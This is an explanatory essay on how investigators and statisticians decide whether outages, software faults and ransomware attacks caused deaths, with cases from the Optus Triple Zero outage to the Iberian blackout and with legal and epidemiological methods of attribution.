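Schott blamed the mistakes on "a lack of care about a critical service" and poor discipline. *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a post on the engineering blog Surfing Complexity, objects that the engineer who locked the gateway correctly followed the procedure that Nokia had chosen and reviewed. It also criticizes Schott for not asking why each choice had made sense to the person who made it. That seems fair, though it is more relevant to preventing another outage than to deciding whether this one killed anybody.

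To trace a death, an investigator has to know when each mistake began to matter. Nokia spread the work over two nights, which left the gateway locked for about 14 hours. A single session would have taken about six, so someone who called at 9 am would have got through, but someone who called at 3 am still would not. Similarly, ignoring the customer who complained at 10:13 am can only have contributed to the deaths of people who needed help after that. Dismissing the alerts just after midnight could have contributed to nearly all the deaths.

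### Why the phones did not switch networks

When a phone can't reach Triple Zero through its own network, it is supposed to use any other network in range, which engineers call *camping on*. Only 66 of the 605 attempts got through this way, on the network of another carrier, Telstra or TPG. Another 84 got through by a different route within Optus's network.

Ordinary calls failed briefly and then connected through another gateway. An emergency call had to register again each time, and the phone had to choose whether to try another gateway, carrier or radio technology. Schott thought the most likely cause was a timer that controlled how long a phone kept trying before it moved on. Optus had cut it from 600 seconds to 10 because some Google Pixel 6A phones couldn't reconnect to Triple Zero after a failed call, and the company wanted them to retry sooner. Other Australian carriers use 150 to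 600 seconds.

In laboratory tests, Apple phones that got a rejection within ten seconds usually tried again by a second route and often succeeded. Phones that got no response searched for a 3G network, although Australia's carriers had shut theirs down. Some then reached another carrier after 40 to 60 seconds, and others never did.

A change meant to help emergency callers may therefore have cut some of them off, but the evidence does not establish that it did. Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* quotes Schott as writing that phones of the same model both succeeded and failed that day, so nobody can say that a particular caller would have got through with the longer timer.

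If callers hung up, it is also harder to work out what would have happened with a different network setting. Schott thought that people in an emergency were unlikely to hold on through 40 to 60 seconds of silence. A court would probably not treat hanging up as an intervening act that breaks the causal chain, since most people would hang up if the phone seemed dead.

### From four linked deaths to two

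When an emergency call fails to connect, the call centre that should have received it has no record of it. Telstra answers Triple Zero calls for the whole country, and it told a Senate inquiry that its systems had worked as intended and detected nothing unusual, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*. Any list of people who might have died therefore had to come from Optus's network data, and it came slowly. At 2:52 pm Optus told the federal communications department that the problem was over and mentioned up to 10 calls, according to deputy secretary James Chisholm's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*. Optus knew of about 100 affected callers only after 8 pm and of more than 600 by midnight, Newell reported in *Optus triple-0 failure*.

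Optus and the police then checked on the callers and found four deaths: an eight-week-old boy and a 68-year-old woman in South Australia, and two men in Perth, aged 74 and 49. The only link at this stage was that someone had tried to call Triple Zero during the outage and apparently failed, and a person who needed help had died. When the fourth death became public, the Western Australian premier, Roger Cook, still called it "potentially linked", according to AAP's *Baby among deaths linked to Optus Triple Zero outage*.

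The boy's death was the first to be removed from the count. His grandmother's call failed, but she immediately got through on another mobile phone in the house. Police preliminarily found that no delay in the ambulance's arrival had caused his death and that the outage was "unlikely" to have contributed to it, according to iTnews' *Optus' Triple Zero failure "unlikely" to have contributed to baby's death*. They called the woman's case more complex. Her husband could not reach the emergency services, and she died at home, according to Hampton's *Optus outage*. Both Perth men had medical episodes, and one of them reached hospital, according to the Broome Advertiser's *Optus outage*.

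In December 2025 Optus said the police had told it that only two deaths were linked to the outage. Information Age's report of this does not say which of the three remaining deaths the police had excluded, or why. Readers can follow the reasoning about the boy and the second phone, but for this second reduction they have only the word of Optus, which has a lot to gain from a lower number.

The same death toll can refer to different people. Schott wrote that Optus's chief executive heard about "the two fatalities known at that point" on the morning after the outage, when the welfare checks were far from finished. These may not be the two deaths that Optus counted in December. The totals also differed. Chisholm gave senators a figure of three, and iTnews' *Optus' 13-hour outage in 2025 lands it back in court* still gave four in July 2026.

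That report was about a case brought by the communications regulator. ACMA (2026) alleges that Optus Mobile committed 1,005 breaches of its duties to give callers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls to it. Each breach carries a maximum penalty of 250,000 Australian dollars. Neither duty depends on anyone coming to harm, so the Federal Court could find every breach proved without deciding whether the outage killed anyone.

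The Senate inquiry examined eight failures since 2018 and reported in September 2026. According to Information Age's *Triple Zero should be taken out of Telstra's hands* (2026), it recommended that a public body take over answering Triple Zero calls and called for a review of the "fragmented" way companies and police check on people whose calls fail. The inquiry did not determine how many people died. The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends* repeated Optus's figure of two deaths and added that coronial investigations were still under way a year after the outage.

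### Reconstructing the calls and measuring the delay

A mistaken report from July 2026 shows why investigators start with the timeline. A software fault in the timekeeping equipment in Telstra's mobile network caused a nationwide outage, and some people couldn't call Triple Zero. Senator Kerrynne Liddle posted on social media that a South Australian had died after apparently failing to get through. Two days later the state's police commissioner, Grant Stevens, was still describing on the radio a failed emergency call and a report to the coroner. By that afternoon police had ruled out a link between the outage and the death, according to InDaily's *Police give major update after outage death* (2026).

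The woman's partner found her unresponsive at 10 am and phoned a neighbour with medical experience, who came at once and called Triple Zero. Telstra's investigation confirmed that both calls connected. An ambulance arrived soon afterwards, and she died in hospital several hours later. The only trouble her partner had with his phone that day was in reaching some relatives from the hospital, and somebody seems to have misunderstood what he said about it.

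Liddle's staff initially refused to give police any information, according to South Australia Police's *Police investigating regional death* (2026). Without the call records, the outage would have looked like a convincing cause of the death, because someone had suddenly fallen ill, the family couldn't get through to anyone, and a senator had said so.

Once the calls are in order, the investigator can measure the delay. The right figure is the difference between when help arrived and when it would have arrived if the first call had connected:

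delay = actual arrival − arrival with a working call

In a hypothetical case, a call fails at 9:00, the caller gets through on a neighbour's phone at 9:07, and the ambulance takes 12 minutes. It arrives at 9:19 instead of 9:12, so the outage delayed it by 7 minutes, although the family will remember waiting for 19. For the baby in South Australia, the delay calculated this way is the time his grandmother took to find another phone and dial.

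The delay is harder to calculate when no call gets through. The investigator has no actual arrival time to subtract from, and has to use other jobs in the area that day to estimate how long an ambulance would have taken. A caller who can't get through also misses the instructions that an emergency operator gives over the phone, such as how to do chest compressions. The formula leaves these out, though they can matter more than the ambulance in the first few minutes.

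### Whether prompt help would have saved the patient

How much a seven-minute delay matters depends on the illness. In a cardiac arrest, where the heart has stopped pumping blood, a common rule of thumb is that the chance of survival falls by 7 to 10 per cent for each minute without resuscitation or a shock from a defibrillator, so seven minutes could easily decide whether the person lives. The same delay would rarely change the outcome for someone with pneumonia, and a person whose main artery has burst may die even if an ambulance arrives immediately.

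Clinicians therefore want to know the cause of death, usually from a post-mortem, and the patient's condition when the first call failed. A man who was still talking when the call failed and collapsed ten minutes later might have been in an ambulance with a defibrillator by then. If his heart had stopped before anyone tried to call, his chances would have been poor even with a working network. Relatives are often the only witnesses and few of them note the time, and when someone dies alone there may be no witness.

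Clinicians can estimate the patient's chances from how similar people fare when help comes promptly. But it is hard to decide who counts as similar. Figures for all cardiac arrests include young athletes as well as people in their nineties with failing kidneys, and the average may fit neither. The clinician has to adjust for what is known about this patient, and two careful doctors may adjust differently.

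### The standard of proof

Coroners in England and Wales judge the evidence on the *balance of probabilities*, which means that a finding must be more likely than not to be true. The UK Supreme Court held in the *Maughan* case in 2020 that this standard applies to every conclusion an inquest can reach, including suicide and unlawful killing.

To establish causation, the coroner asks whether the event probably made a more than minimal contribution to the death. This is a form of *material contribution*, a legal standard that does not require the event to be the sole cause. A coroner can therefore find that a late ambulance contributed to a death even if the illness was the main cause. But because the contribution must be probable, it is not normally enough that a faster ambulance *might* have saved the patient.

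Adding up verdicts reached under this standard does not give a reliable death toll, because the standard was designed for deciding one case at a time. Suppose ten patients' ambulances all come too late, and each patient would have had a 40 per cent chance of surviving with prompt help and had no chance without it. On average, the delay killed four of them. But each would probably have died anyway, so a coroner who applied the standard correctly and relied only on these figures would attribute none of the ten deaths to the delay. If the chance had been 60 per cent, the same coroner would attribute all ten to it, although the true number would be about six.

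Criminal courts require much stronger proof, because guilt must be established beyond reasonable doubt. A coroner and a prosecutor can therefore properly reach opposite conclusions from the same ambulance log and post-mortem.

### Four disputed cases

German prosecutors had to meet the criminal standard in 2020, after *ransomware* (malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays) disabled the computers of University Hospital Düsseldorf. The hospital stopped taking emergency patients, and an ambulance carrying a 78-year-old woman with a damaged aorta, the body's main artery, had to go on to Wuppertal. Her treatment began about an hour late. Prosecutors in Cologne opened an investigation into negligent homicide, and newspapers around the world reported her death as apparently the first from a cyberattack. The timeline and the delay were clear, but two months later the prosecutors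 dropped that part of the case because the medical evidence indicated she was so ill that she would probably have died in Düsseldorf too.

A death in London in 2024 has stronger medical evidence behind it, though the causal claim is looser. That June, ransomware hit Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several of the city's hospitals. A year later, King's College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust confirmed that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption. Its safety investigation had identified several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result because of the attack.

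The trust's finding of "one contributing factor" is weaker than the claim in some headlines that the attack killed a patient. The patient might have died even if the result had come back on time. But the trust's investigators had the medical notes and knew what staff were waiting for, which is more than researchers have when they estimate deaths from hospital attacks across a whole population. NHS patient safety investigations exist to help hospitals learn and don't rule on the cause of death, so the trust did not decide what killed the patient, as a coroner would.

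The London Ambulance Service switched to a computerized dispatch system on 26 October 1992. The system lost track of where ambulances were, some crews arrived late, and some calls got more than one ambulance. Anxious callers rang back, which added to the load. Within days, the press reported claims that 20 or 30 people might have died. Some of the delays probably did harm, but nobody has backed the figure with a list of patients, the length of each delay and a medical opinion on whether it made a difference, so the figure should not go into any tally of deaths caused by software.

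The London failure also involved both design and malfunction. The official inquiry, which reported in 1993, found that the computers had broadly worked as intended on the first two days, but that the design was badly flawed. The system crashed completely on 4 November because of a programming error that used up a little of the server's memory with each dispatch until none was left. An investigator would therefore be tracing a death on 27 October to the design and one on 4 November to the bug.

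Only the fourth case involves AI. In August 2023, a vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and two driverless taxis run by the company Cruise stopped near the scene. Fire department staff reported that the taxis had delayed the ambulance, and the patient died soon after arriving at hospital. Cruise denied causing a delay, saying that one taxi had soon moved on, other traffic was getting past the second, and the ambulance left as soon as the patient was on board.

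The AI's role was unusually easy to identify because both sides agreed that the cars had driven themselves to where they stopped. They disagreed about whether the ambulance had been delayed, and how often robotaxis crash has little bearing on that question. The cars' cameras had recorded the scene, so the best evidence of the delay belonged to the company accused of causing it. An investigator would want that video, the ambulance's log and a doctor's opinion on the injuries. If the patient could not have survived the injuries, the cars would not have caused the death, even if the fire department was right about the delay.

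## How are deaths counted when no single death can be traced to an outage?

A stroke patient who dies because an outage delayed a scan looks much like one who dies on any other day, and if the outage covers half a country, there may be no list of failed calls to start from. Statisticians can still estimate how many more people died than would have died without the outage, though nobody can observe the second number and deaths fluctuate anyway. The best-studied cases are blackouts, a hurricane and ransomware attacks on hospitals. There is no sign that AI caused any of them.

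### The smallest excess that shows

The table applies the square-root rule for chance variation to a two-day outage in an imaginary city and an imaginary country. Excess deaths count as visible once they reach about twice that variation.

| | City with 150 deaths a day | Country with 8,000 deaths a day |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths in two days | 300 | 16,000 |
| Typical chance variation | 17 | 126 |
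| Excess that begins to stand out | about 34 | about 250 |
| The same excess as a share of expected deaths | 11 per cent | 1.6 per cent |

Analysts can detect a smaller percentage rise in a country's death figures than in a city's, but a rise too small to detect nationally can still amount to many more deaths. An outage that killed 100 people in one city would be obvious in the city's figures but undetectable in the country's. Analysts therefore try to count only deaths in the places, age groups and days that the outage affected. They should choose these before looking at the data, since anyone who tries enough combinations will find an excess somewhere by chance.

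These limits are also optimistic because the square-root rule treats deaths as independent, but a cold spell or an influenza outbreak kills many people in the same week.

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world, many of them in hospitals. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals whose networks they had been scanning. They measured which services went down, not what happened to patients, so their work can't show how many people died, if any. National death figures wouldn't settle the question either. The United States has slightly more deaths a day than the imaginary country, so the outage could have killed 200 Americans in two days without a noticeable rise in those figures.

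Researchers would have a better chance of finding any deaths caused by an outage if they compared hospitals whose systems went down with hospitals whose systems stayed up. They could not do this if a defect hit every hospital on the same day, as a defect in a very widely used AI system might.

### New York in August 2003

On 14 August 2003 the power failed across much of the northeastern United States and Ontario. A software fault helped the failure spread. Shortly after 2 pm, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, stopped working without the operators realising. Over the next two hours, several power lines sagged into trees and switched off without setting off an alarm. When the operators understood what was happening, they had little time left to contain it. The joint American and Canadian investigation also blamed the company for not trimming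 the trees and for understanding its own network poorly.

New York lost power at about 4:10 pm on a day when temperatures were above 90°F (32°C). Power was not fully restored until the following evening, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*.

Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated that the blackout caused about 90 excess deaths in the city. Deaths from accidents rose by 122 per cent (95 per cent interval 28 to 287) and deaths from disease by 25 per cent (12 to 41). The intervals are roughly the ranges of values that the data do not rule out. The interval for accidents is so wide because few people die in accidents on any one day. The conference abstract *Lights Out* explains that the baseline came from a model of the city's daily deaths from 1987 to 2005 that allowed for weather, season, day of the week and long-term trends.

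New York in 2003 had about as many deaths a day as the imaginary city, so an excess of 90 deaths was far above the limit of 34. The NYC Health Department found that deaths from all causes also rose around much smaller blackouts in 1999 and 2006.

The 90 deaths are an estimate of the *blackout's* effect, compared with two ordinary August days. How many of them can be attributed to the alarm software depends on what FirstEnergy's operators would have done with working alarms. They might have cut off some customers around Cleveland early enough to save the rest of the network. If, for illustration, working alarms would have given them an even chance of succeeding, the expected number of New York deaths due to the software would be 45. No study of death records can show whether an even chance is the right figure.

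### Two baselines for the Iberian blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours on 28 April 2025. European grid experts traced the blackout to voltages that rose out of control. Officials reported eight deaths, seven of them in Spain. Four were linked to makeshift sources of light, heat or power, such as generators that give off carbon monoxide indoors.

Two studies have estimated excess deaths in Spain over the day of the blackout and the two days after it. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) estimated 147, with an interval from −35 to 330. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimated 167, with an interval from 28 to 300. By the usual convention, only the second estimate is statistically significant,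 although the two differ by just 20 deaths.

That contrast depends partly on how the first group combined the days. Its daily estimates each had a margin of about 60 deaths either way, and its three-day margin of about 182 is simply the three daily margins added together. Adding them is right if the model's errors on all three days go in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the margin is

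√(60² + 61² + 61²) ≈ 105

This would give an interval of about 42 to 252, which excludes zero. The correct margin is probably somewhere between the two, so it would be unwise to conclude much from which interval crosses zero.

García-García and colleagues also made a simpler, more informative comparison. They calculated the excess deaths over the three days starting on each of 162 spring days in six different years. The blackout's excess of 147 was the twelfth highest. Their model predicted 3,483 deaths for the three days of the blackout period. If deaths varied only by chance, the standard deviation would be the square root of that number, about 59, and an excess of 147 or more would occur about once in 160 periods, but it occurred twelve times. The periods overlap, so one bad week can account for several of the twelve, but deaths clearly vary much more than by chance alone. On this evidence,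 a rise of that size could well have happened without a blackout.

The second group's baseline was more elaborate. In outline, Konstantinoudis and Riou used this model for each age group, sex and country:

log(expected death rate) = region + day of the week + season + public holidays + temperature + long-term trend

The temperature term covers the previous 21 days, since cold weather can keep killing people for weeks. They tried three versions of the long-term trend and kept the one that best predicted deaths one week at a time, up to the eve of the blackout. Covid-19 also distorted death rates for years, so García-García and colleagues left the main pandemic years out of their comparison. Konstantinoudis and Riou dropped only the weeks with more than 100 confirmed Covid deaths, because they wanted the remaining weeks to show recent trends.

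They deliberately left air pollution out of their model, even though it affects death rates. A blackout stops factories and changes traffic, so it may also change pollution, which could in turn cause some of the deaths. Adjusting for pollution would remove those deaths from the blackout's total.

The two groups disagree about who died. García-García and colleagues estimated that 94 of their 147 excess deaths were among people aged 65 to 84. Konstantinoudis and Riou estimated that 99 of their 167 were among people aged 85 and over, nearly all of them women. Both groups used Spain's official daily death records, so the difference probably comes from their baselines. The intervals overlap, and a health service deciding whom to protect in the next blackout shouldn't rely on either breakdown.

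Portugal had no detectable excess deaths. The three-day estimate was 6, with an interval from −65 to 73, so the result is compatible with no excess deaths or with about 70. Null results can also be lost when later papers cite them. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite Yamasaki and colleagues' *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*, a study of a typhoon blackout around Tokyo, for an 11 per cent rise in deaths, but the study says the outages had little effect on mortality.

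The blackout also disrupted the counting of deaths. Spain's monitoring system normally receives a death record about four days after the death is certified, and the blackout cut off these notifications for several days. García-García and colleagues report that the missing records arrived later and the final counts were sound. However, a count taken in the first few days would have been too low.

### Deaths brought forward

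Neither country showed excess deaths on the day of the blackout. Spain showed an excess over the next two days, but it had largely disappeared when measured over the full week, for which Konstantinoudis and Riou estimate 72 excess deaths, with an interval from −202 to 319. They suggest that the blackout may have killed very frail people who would have died within days anyway, leaving fewer deaths later in the week. Epidemiologists call this *mortality displacement* or *harvesting*.

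Their own figures by age don't fit that explanation well. Among people aged 85 and over, who are the most likely to be close to death, the estimated excess rose from 99 after three days to 127 after seven. The younger groups had fewer deaths than expected later in the week. The seven-day interval is also so wide that it includes both zero and the original 167. Extending the count from three days to seven adds four days of ordinary variation, and this alone could hide a real excess from a short event.

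Displacement was easier to rule out in New York. Anderson and Bell looked for a dip in deaths after the blackout and found instead that the risk of death stayed slightly raised for the rest of August.

Whether to count deaths that an outage brought forward depends on the purpose of the count. If an outage stops a patient's oxygen supply on Monday and she would otherwise have died on Friday, the outage caused her death on Monday under the but-for test. It shortened her life by four days, while a fatal delay might shorten a healthy 30-year-old's life by fifty years. A count of excess deaths that ends on Wednesday gives the two deaths equal weight, but one that runs into the following week may not include hers, because she would have died by then anyway.

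### Ransomware in American hospitals

A ransomware attack on a hospital is far too small to show up in a city's death figures, so in *Hacked to Pieces?* Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) combined many attacks. Their records came from a commercial monitoring company, breach reports to the US government and news coverage. In an earlier draft with the same title, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay counted 374 attacks on American healthcare providers from 2016 to 2021, 74 of which affected a total of 163 hospitals.

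They linked these records to claims data from Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. In the first week of an attack, hospitals treated 17 to 24 per cent fewer patients, and the number recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34 to 38 per cent. Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026) reproduces the published abstract with these figures.

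The study was not certain to find any deaths. Neprash told the health policy podcast Tradeoffs (2023) that much American medical care does nothing for patients' health, so a hospital that provided less care for a week might have done no harm.

The study concentrates on patients who were already in hospital when the attack began, because an attack changes who arrives afterwards. Hospitals under attack turn ambulances away. The draft found that 26 per cent fewer emergency patients came by ambulance in the first week, and that heart attacks, strokes and severe infections made up a smaller share of admissions. The death rate among new patients could therefore fall because the sickest people had gone elsewhere.

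This reasoning holds only if hospitals could not anticipate the attack. Neprash got the idea for the study from an earlier Tradeoffs episode, in which a ransom negotiator described how hard it was to predict where attackers would strike. In their published appendix, Neprash and colleagues tested this assumption and found that a hospital's patient numbers, revenue or death rate in one week did not predict an attack in the next.

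There was another difficulty. People who are in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than people who have recently gone home, because someone who stays three weeks is more likely to be there when an attack begins than someone who stays one night. The study removes this difference by measuring it at hospitals that were not under attack:

effect = (A − B) − (C − D)

Here A is the death rate of patients present at an attacked hospital when the attack began, and B is the rate for patients who had left that hospital in the weeks before. C and D are the same two rates, over the same dates, at comparison hospitals. This method, called *difference-in-differences*, also adjusts for patients' age, chronic illness, intensive care and other characteristics.

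Neprash and colleagues used two sets of comparison hospitals. The main set was similar hospitals in the same state but outside the attacked hospital's area, so they would not receive its diverted patients. The other set was hospitals that attackers hit at least five weeks later. The estimated increase in the death rate was 1.27 percentage points, or about 13 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, using the main set, and 1.40 points using the other.

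The headline percentages come from dividing those increases by the average death rates among all the patients studied, which were 3.74 and 3.64 per cent. But patients still in hospital when an attack began would normally have died more often than average. At the comparison hospitals, before any adjustment for illness, the death rate for such patients was 2 to 3 percentage points higher than for those who had already left. Their usual death rate was therefore nearer 6 per cent, and the increase is about a fifth to a quarter of that. The number of extra deaths is the same either way, so the percentage-point figure is safer to quote.

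### How the ransomware estimate changed

In October 2023 Neprash told Tradeoffs that the increase in deaths ranged from 20 to 35 per cent. The table compares an early draft with the published version.

| Version | Compared with other hospitals in the same state | Compared with hospitals attacked later |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier draft | +0.77 points (21 per cent) | +1.2 points (36 per cent) |
| Published in 2026 | +1.27 points (34 per cent) | +1.40 points (38 per cent) |

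The lowest estimate rose by almost two thirds between the draft and the published version. The draft's figure was also statistically weak, since a difference that large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time if attacks had no effect. Both published estimates pass the stricter 1 per cent test. The clearest change between the versions is in the first comparison group. The draft used the other general hospitals in the state, while the published version used only those that resembled the attacked ones, which cut the number of hospitals from 1,926 to 873. The comparison hospitals set the baseline, and the choice of them probably accounts for much of the change in the estimates.

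SecureWorld (2024) reported that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. Paubox, an email security company, attributes this figure to an earlier working version of the study. The published abstract and appendix do not include a death toll.

The old range can be roughly reconstructed. It fits the draft's two estimates if about 5,500 Medicare patients were in attacked hospitals when the attacks began:

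5,500 × 0.0077 ≈ 42

5,500 × 0.012 ≈ 66

If the number of patients is still about right, the published estimates imply 70 to 77 deaths. Neither range includes the statistical uncertainty. The main published estimate has a 95 per cent interval of about 0.4 to 2.1 points, which would mean about 20 to 120 deaths.

Even 77 deaths over 74 attacks is only about one per attack. The true total may well be higher, because these figures leave out younger people, older people with private Medicare plans, patients admitted during an attack and anyone who died in a diverted ambulance.

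Several of the study's other results help judge how reliable the main one is. When McGlave and colleagues looked only at the 31 attacks that visibly disrupted care, the increase was larger, at 1.28 to 1.87 points, as one would expect if the disruption killed people. It was larger still for Black patients, at about 2.2 points. Neprash and colleagues dropped the two biggest attacks and still found increases of 1.15 and 1.26 points, though with more uncertainty.

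The draft reports no similar increase in deaths within 30 days of leaving hospital, the study's other measure of mortality. The attacks may have brought some deaths forward by a few weeks. Or patients who would have gone home to die may have stayed in hospital because their discharge paperwork was delayed, which would raise deaths in hospital without raising the total. The longer period may also have contained too many unrelated deaths for the effect to show. The results tables in the published appendix cover only deaths in hospital, so they don't help to choose between these explanations.

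Nearby hospitals took in most of the displaced patients, and the study found no rise in deaths among patients already in them. The estimate for each attacked hospital's nearest neighbour was close to zero, but with a margin of 0.9 points either way, the true effect could be almost half the upper limit for the attacked hospitals. Particular groups of patients may still have been harmed. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review of the research, describes a study of people who went to hospitals near one under attack after their hearts stopped outside hospital. The share who survived with good brain function fell from 40 to 4.5 per cent, but 4.5 per cent could mean one survivor among 22 patients, in which case two or three more survivors would change the rate a great deal.

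### Deaths that appear months later

Fox News, covering Anderson and Bell's work, reported that disaster tolls usually include only deaths with an obvious link to the event, such as drownings, even when the disaster also cuts off the power. Such tolls can miss many deaths, as happened after Hurricane Maria, which hit Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and left parts of the island without electricity for most of a year. The official death toll stayed at 64 until August 2018.

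By then a team that included Harvard researchers had surveyed 3,299 households and estimated 4,645 excess deaths by the end of 2017. The interval was wide, from 793 to 8,498, because a survey of that size finds only a few dozen deaths. Researchers at George Washington University, working for the Puerto Rican government, used death registrations instead and got much narrower intervals. They estimated 1,271 excess deaths by the end of October, 2,098 by the end of December and 2,975 by the end of February 2018. The government adopted the last figure.

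More than half of those deaths came after October, so an investigator who stopped counting then would have missed them. But counting for longer makes the baseline harder to set. About 8 per cent of the population left Puerto Rico in the months after the storm, and a baseline that wasn't adjusted for this would be too high, making the estimate of excess deaths too low.

The Maria total combines the effects of wind, floods, blocked roads and lost electricity. Researchers can isolate the effect of losing electricity by comparing people who went through the same storm with and without power. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* (Skarha and colleagues, 2021) did this for Florida nursing homes after Hurricane Irma. Deaths were about 25 per cent higher in the first seven days in homes that lost power than in homes that kept it, and about 10 per cent higher over 30 days.

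If deaths normally come at a steady rate, 25 per cent extra over seven days equals 1.75 days' worth of normal deaths, while 10 per cent extra over 30 days equals three days' worth. The total excess was therefore still growing after the first week. The percentage fell because the longer period contained more ordinary deaths, so the fall from 25 to 10 per cent is not evidence of displacement.

Counting deaths over a whole year can also produce an excess that the event could not have caused. The WannaCry ransomware disrupted English hospitals for about a week in May 2017. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality* found that hospitals affected by the attack had a mortality index about 7 points higher that year. On the usual scale, where 100 is the expected number of deaths, this means about 7 per cent more deaths over the year. For one week to account for all of them,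 deaths that week would have had to be nearly five times the normal number, but researchers at Imperial College London who examined that week found no significant rise. The affected hospitals probably differed from the others in ways unrelated to the attack, perhaps in having older equipment or less money.

Some delayed deaths may come from the response to an attack. Researchers at Vanderbilt University compared more than 3,000 American hospitals, about a tenth of which had suffered a data breach, and found more deaths among heart patients in the months and years after a breach, according to Krebs on Security (2019). They blamed the security measures that hospitals introduced afterwards, such as extra login steps, which can slow down urgent care. This is plausible, but the breach records also include misplaced laptops and staff who looked at the wrong file, and a hospital that misplaces laptops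 may have other problems that affect care.

Attacks could also cause deaths by draining a hospital's finances. *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* (McDill, 2026) reports that Neprash's team received a $2.4 million federal grant in July 2026 for the first study of the attacks' long-term effects on rural hospitals and those that mainly serve poor patients. Such hospitals may have to make cuts to cover their losses. If one closes its maternity ward a year after an attack and a woman dies on the longer drive to the next one, a study that follows hospitals for only five weeks will not count her death.

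## What can a rise in the death rate prove about one victim or one cause?

Suppose an outage disables the computers at several hospitals, and 4 in every 100 of their patients die within 30 days. At similar hospitals whose computers kept working, 3 in 100 die. One patient's widow wants to know whether the outage killed him. If no record shows that it delayed his treatment, those two death rates may be her only evidence.

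The rates can't give her a yes or a no, but they do put limits on the answer. The *probability of necessity* (PN) is the chance that a person who was exposed to an event and died would have lived without the exposure. The *relative risk* (RR) is the death rate among exposed people divided by the rate among comparable unexposed people, here 4/3, or about 1.33. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, prove that if nothing but the exposure explains the difference between the groups, PN lies between these bounds:

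lower bound = 1 − 1/RR, or 0 if that is negative

upper bound = (survival rate without exposure)/(death rate with exposure), or 1 if that is more than 1

For the outage, the lower bound is 1 − 3/4 = 1/4. The upper bound is 0.97/0.04, which is above 1 and so is capped at 1. At least a quarter of the deaths would not have happened without the outage, and the data alone cannot rule out that this is true of all of them.

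The gap is so wide because an outage might save some patients while it kills others. The table shows three ways in which 400 of 10,000 patients could die with the outage and 300 without it.

| Killed by the outage | Saved by the outage | Would have died either way | Share of the 400 deaths that needed the outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 300 | 25 per cent |
| 200 | 100 | 200 | 50 per cent |
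| 400 | 300 | 0 | 100 per cent |

If the outage saved nobody, an assumption epidemiologists call "no prevention", the lower bound is exact and PN is 25 per cent. An outage could save someone by cancelling an operation that would have killed them, but it is hard to believe this happened 300 times, so PN is probably not far above 25 per cent.

The assumption is much less plausible for an AI system that takes over a job from people. The dispatcher described earlier saved 100 callers and caused the deaths of 100 others, so the relative risk is 1 and the lower bound is zero.

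The upper bound is useful when a condition is usually fatal. Suppose 90 per cent of cardiac arrest patients die with prompt help and 95 per cent die during an outage. The lower bound is about 5 per cent and the upper bound is 0.10/0.95, or about 11 per cent. Few of these patients would have lived even with prompt help, so the outage can't have made the difference for many of them.

The ransomware attacks raised deaths among patients already in hospital by about a fifth to a quarter. The chance that an attack caused a particular death among these patients is therefore at least 17 to 20 per cent, before allowing for statistical error.

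### Better evidence about the groups

The bounds are only as reliable as the comparison between the groups, and Tian and Pearl use an invented lawsuit to show how misleading a single comparison can be. In a randomized trial, 16 of every 1,000 people who got a drug died, against 14 of every 1,000 who did not. Those figures alone suggest a 12.5 per cent probability that the drug killed a particular man who took it and died. But records of people who chose for themselves whether to take the drug show 2 deaths among 1,000 users and 28 among 1,000 non-users.

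The drug killed both users who died, so PN is 100 per cent, even though the drug at first seems to have protected its users. The trial implies that if none of the 2,000 had taken the drug, 28 would have died. The 28 non-users who died account for all of those deaths, so none of the users would have died without the drug.

Tian and Pearl made up these numbers to illustrate the point, and nobody assigns outages to hospitals at random. But a hospital could collect both experimental and observational data on an AI triage tool if it tested the tool on randomly chosen patients and then let doctors decide when to use it.

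Facts about the victim can also narrow the bounds. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 hospital patients were waiting for a stroke scan. Normally 80 of them would die, but 180 died during the outage, while deaths among the other 9,000 stayed at 220. For a stroke patient who died, the lower bound is 1 − 80/180, or 56 per cent. For any other patient who died, it is zero. The widow could therefore get a very different answer if she learned that her husband was waiting for a scan. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives narrower bounds from this kind of information, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) derives them from partial knowledge of how the causes are connected.

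### Why courts look for a doubled risk

Most civil cases, like inquests, turn on the balance of probabilities. The lower bound passes 50 per cent when the relative risk passes 2:

1 − 1/2 = 1/2

American courts have used this as a rule of thumb since at least the 1980s, mostly in cases about vaccines, radiation and chemicals. None of the rulings discussed here concerned AI. In *Cook v. United States* (1982), a federal court in California held that people who developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, after a swine flu vaccination could meet their burden of proof if vaccination had more than doubled the risk. Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation*, a post on an American lawyer's blog, lists that ruling and others. The 1994 edition of the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which many American judges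 consult, also required a relative risk above 2.0.

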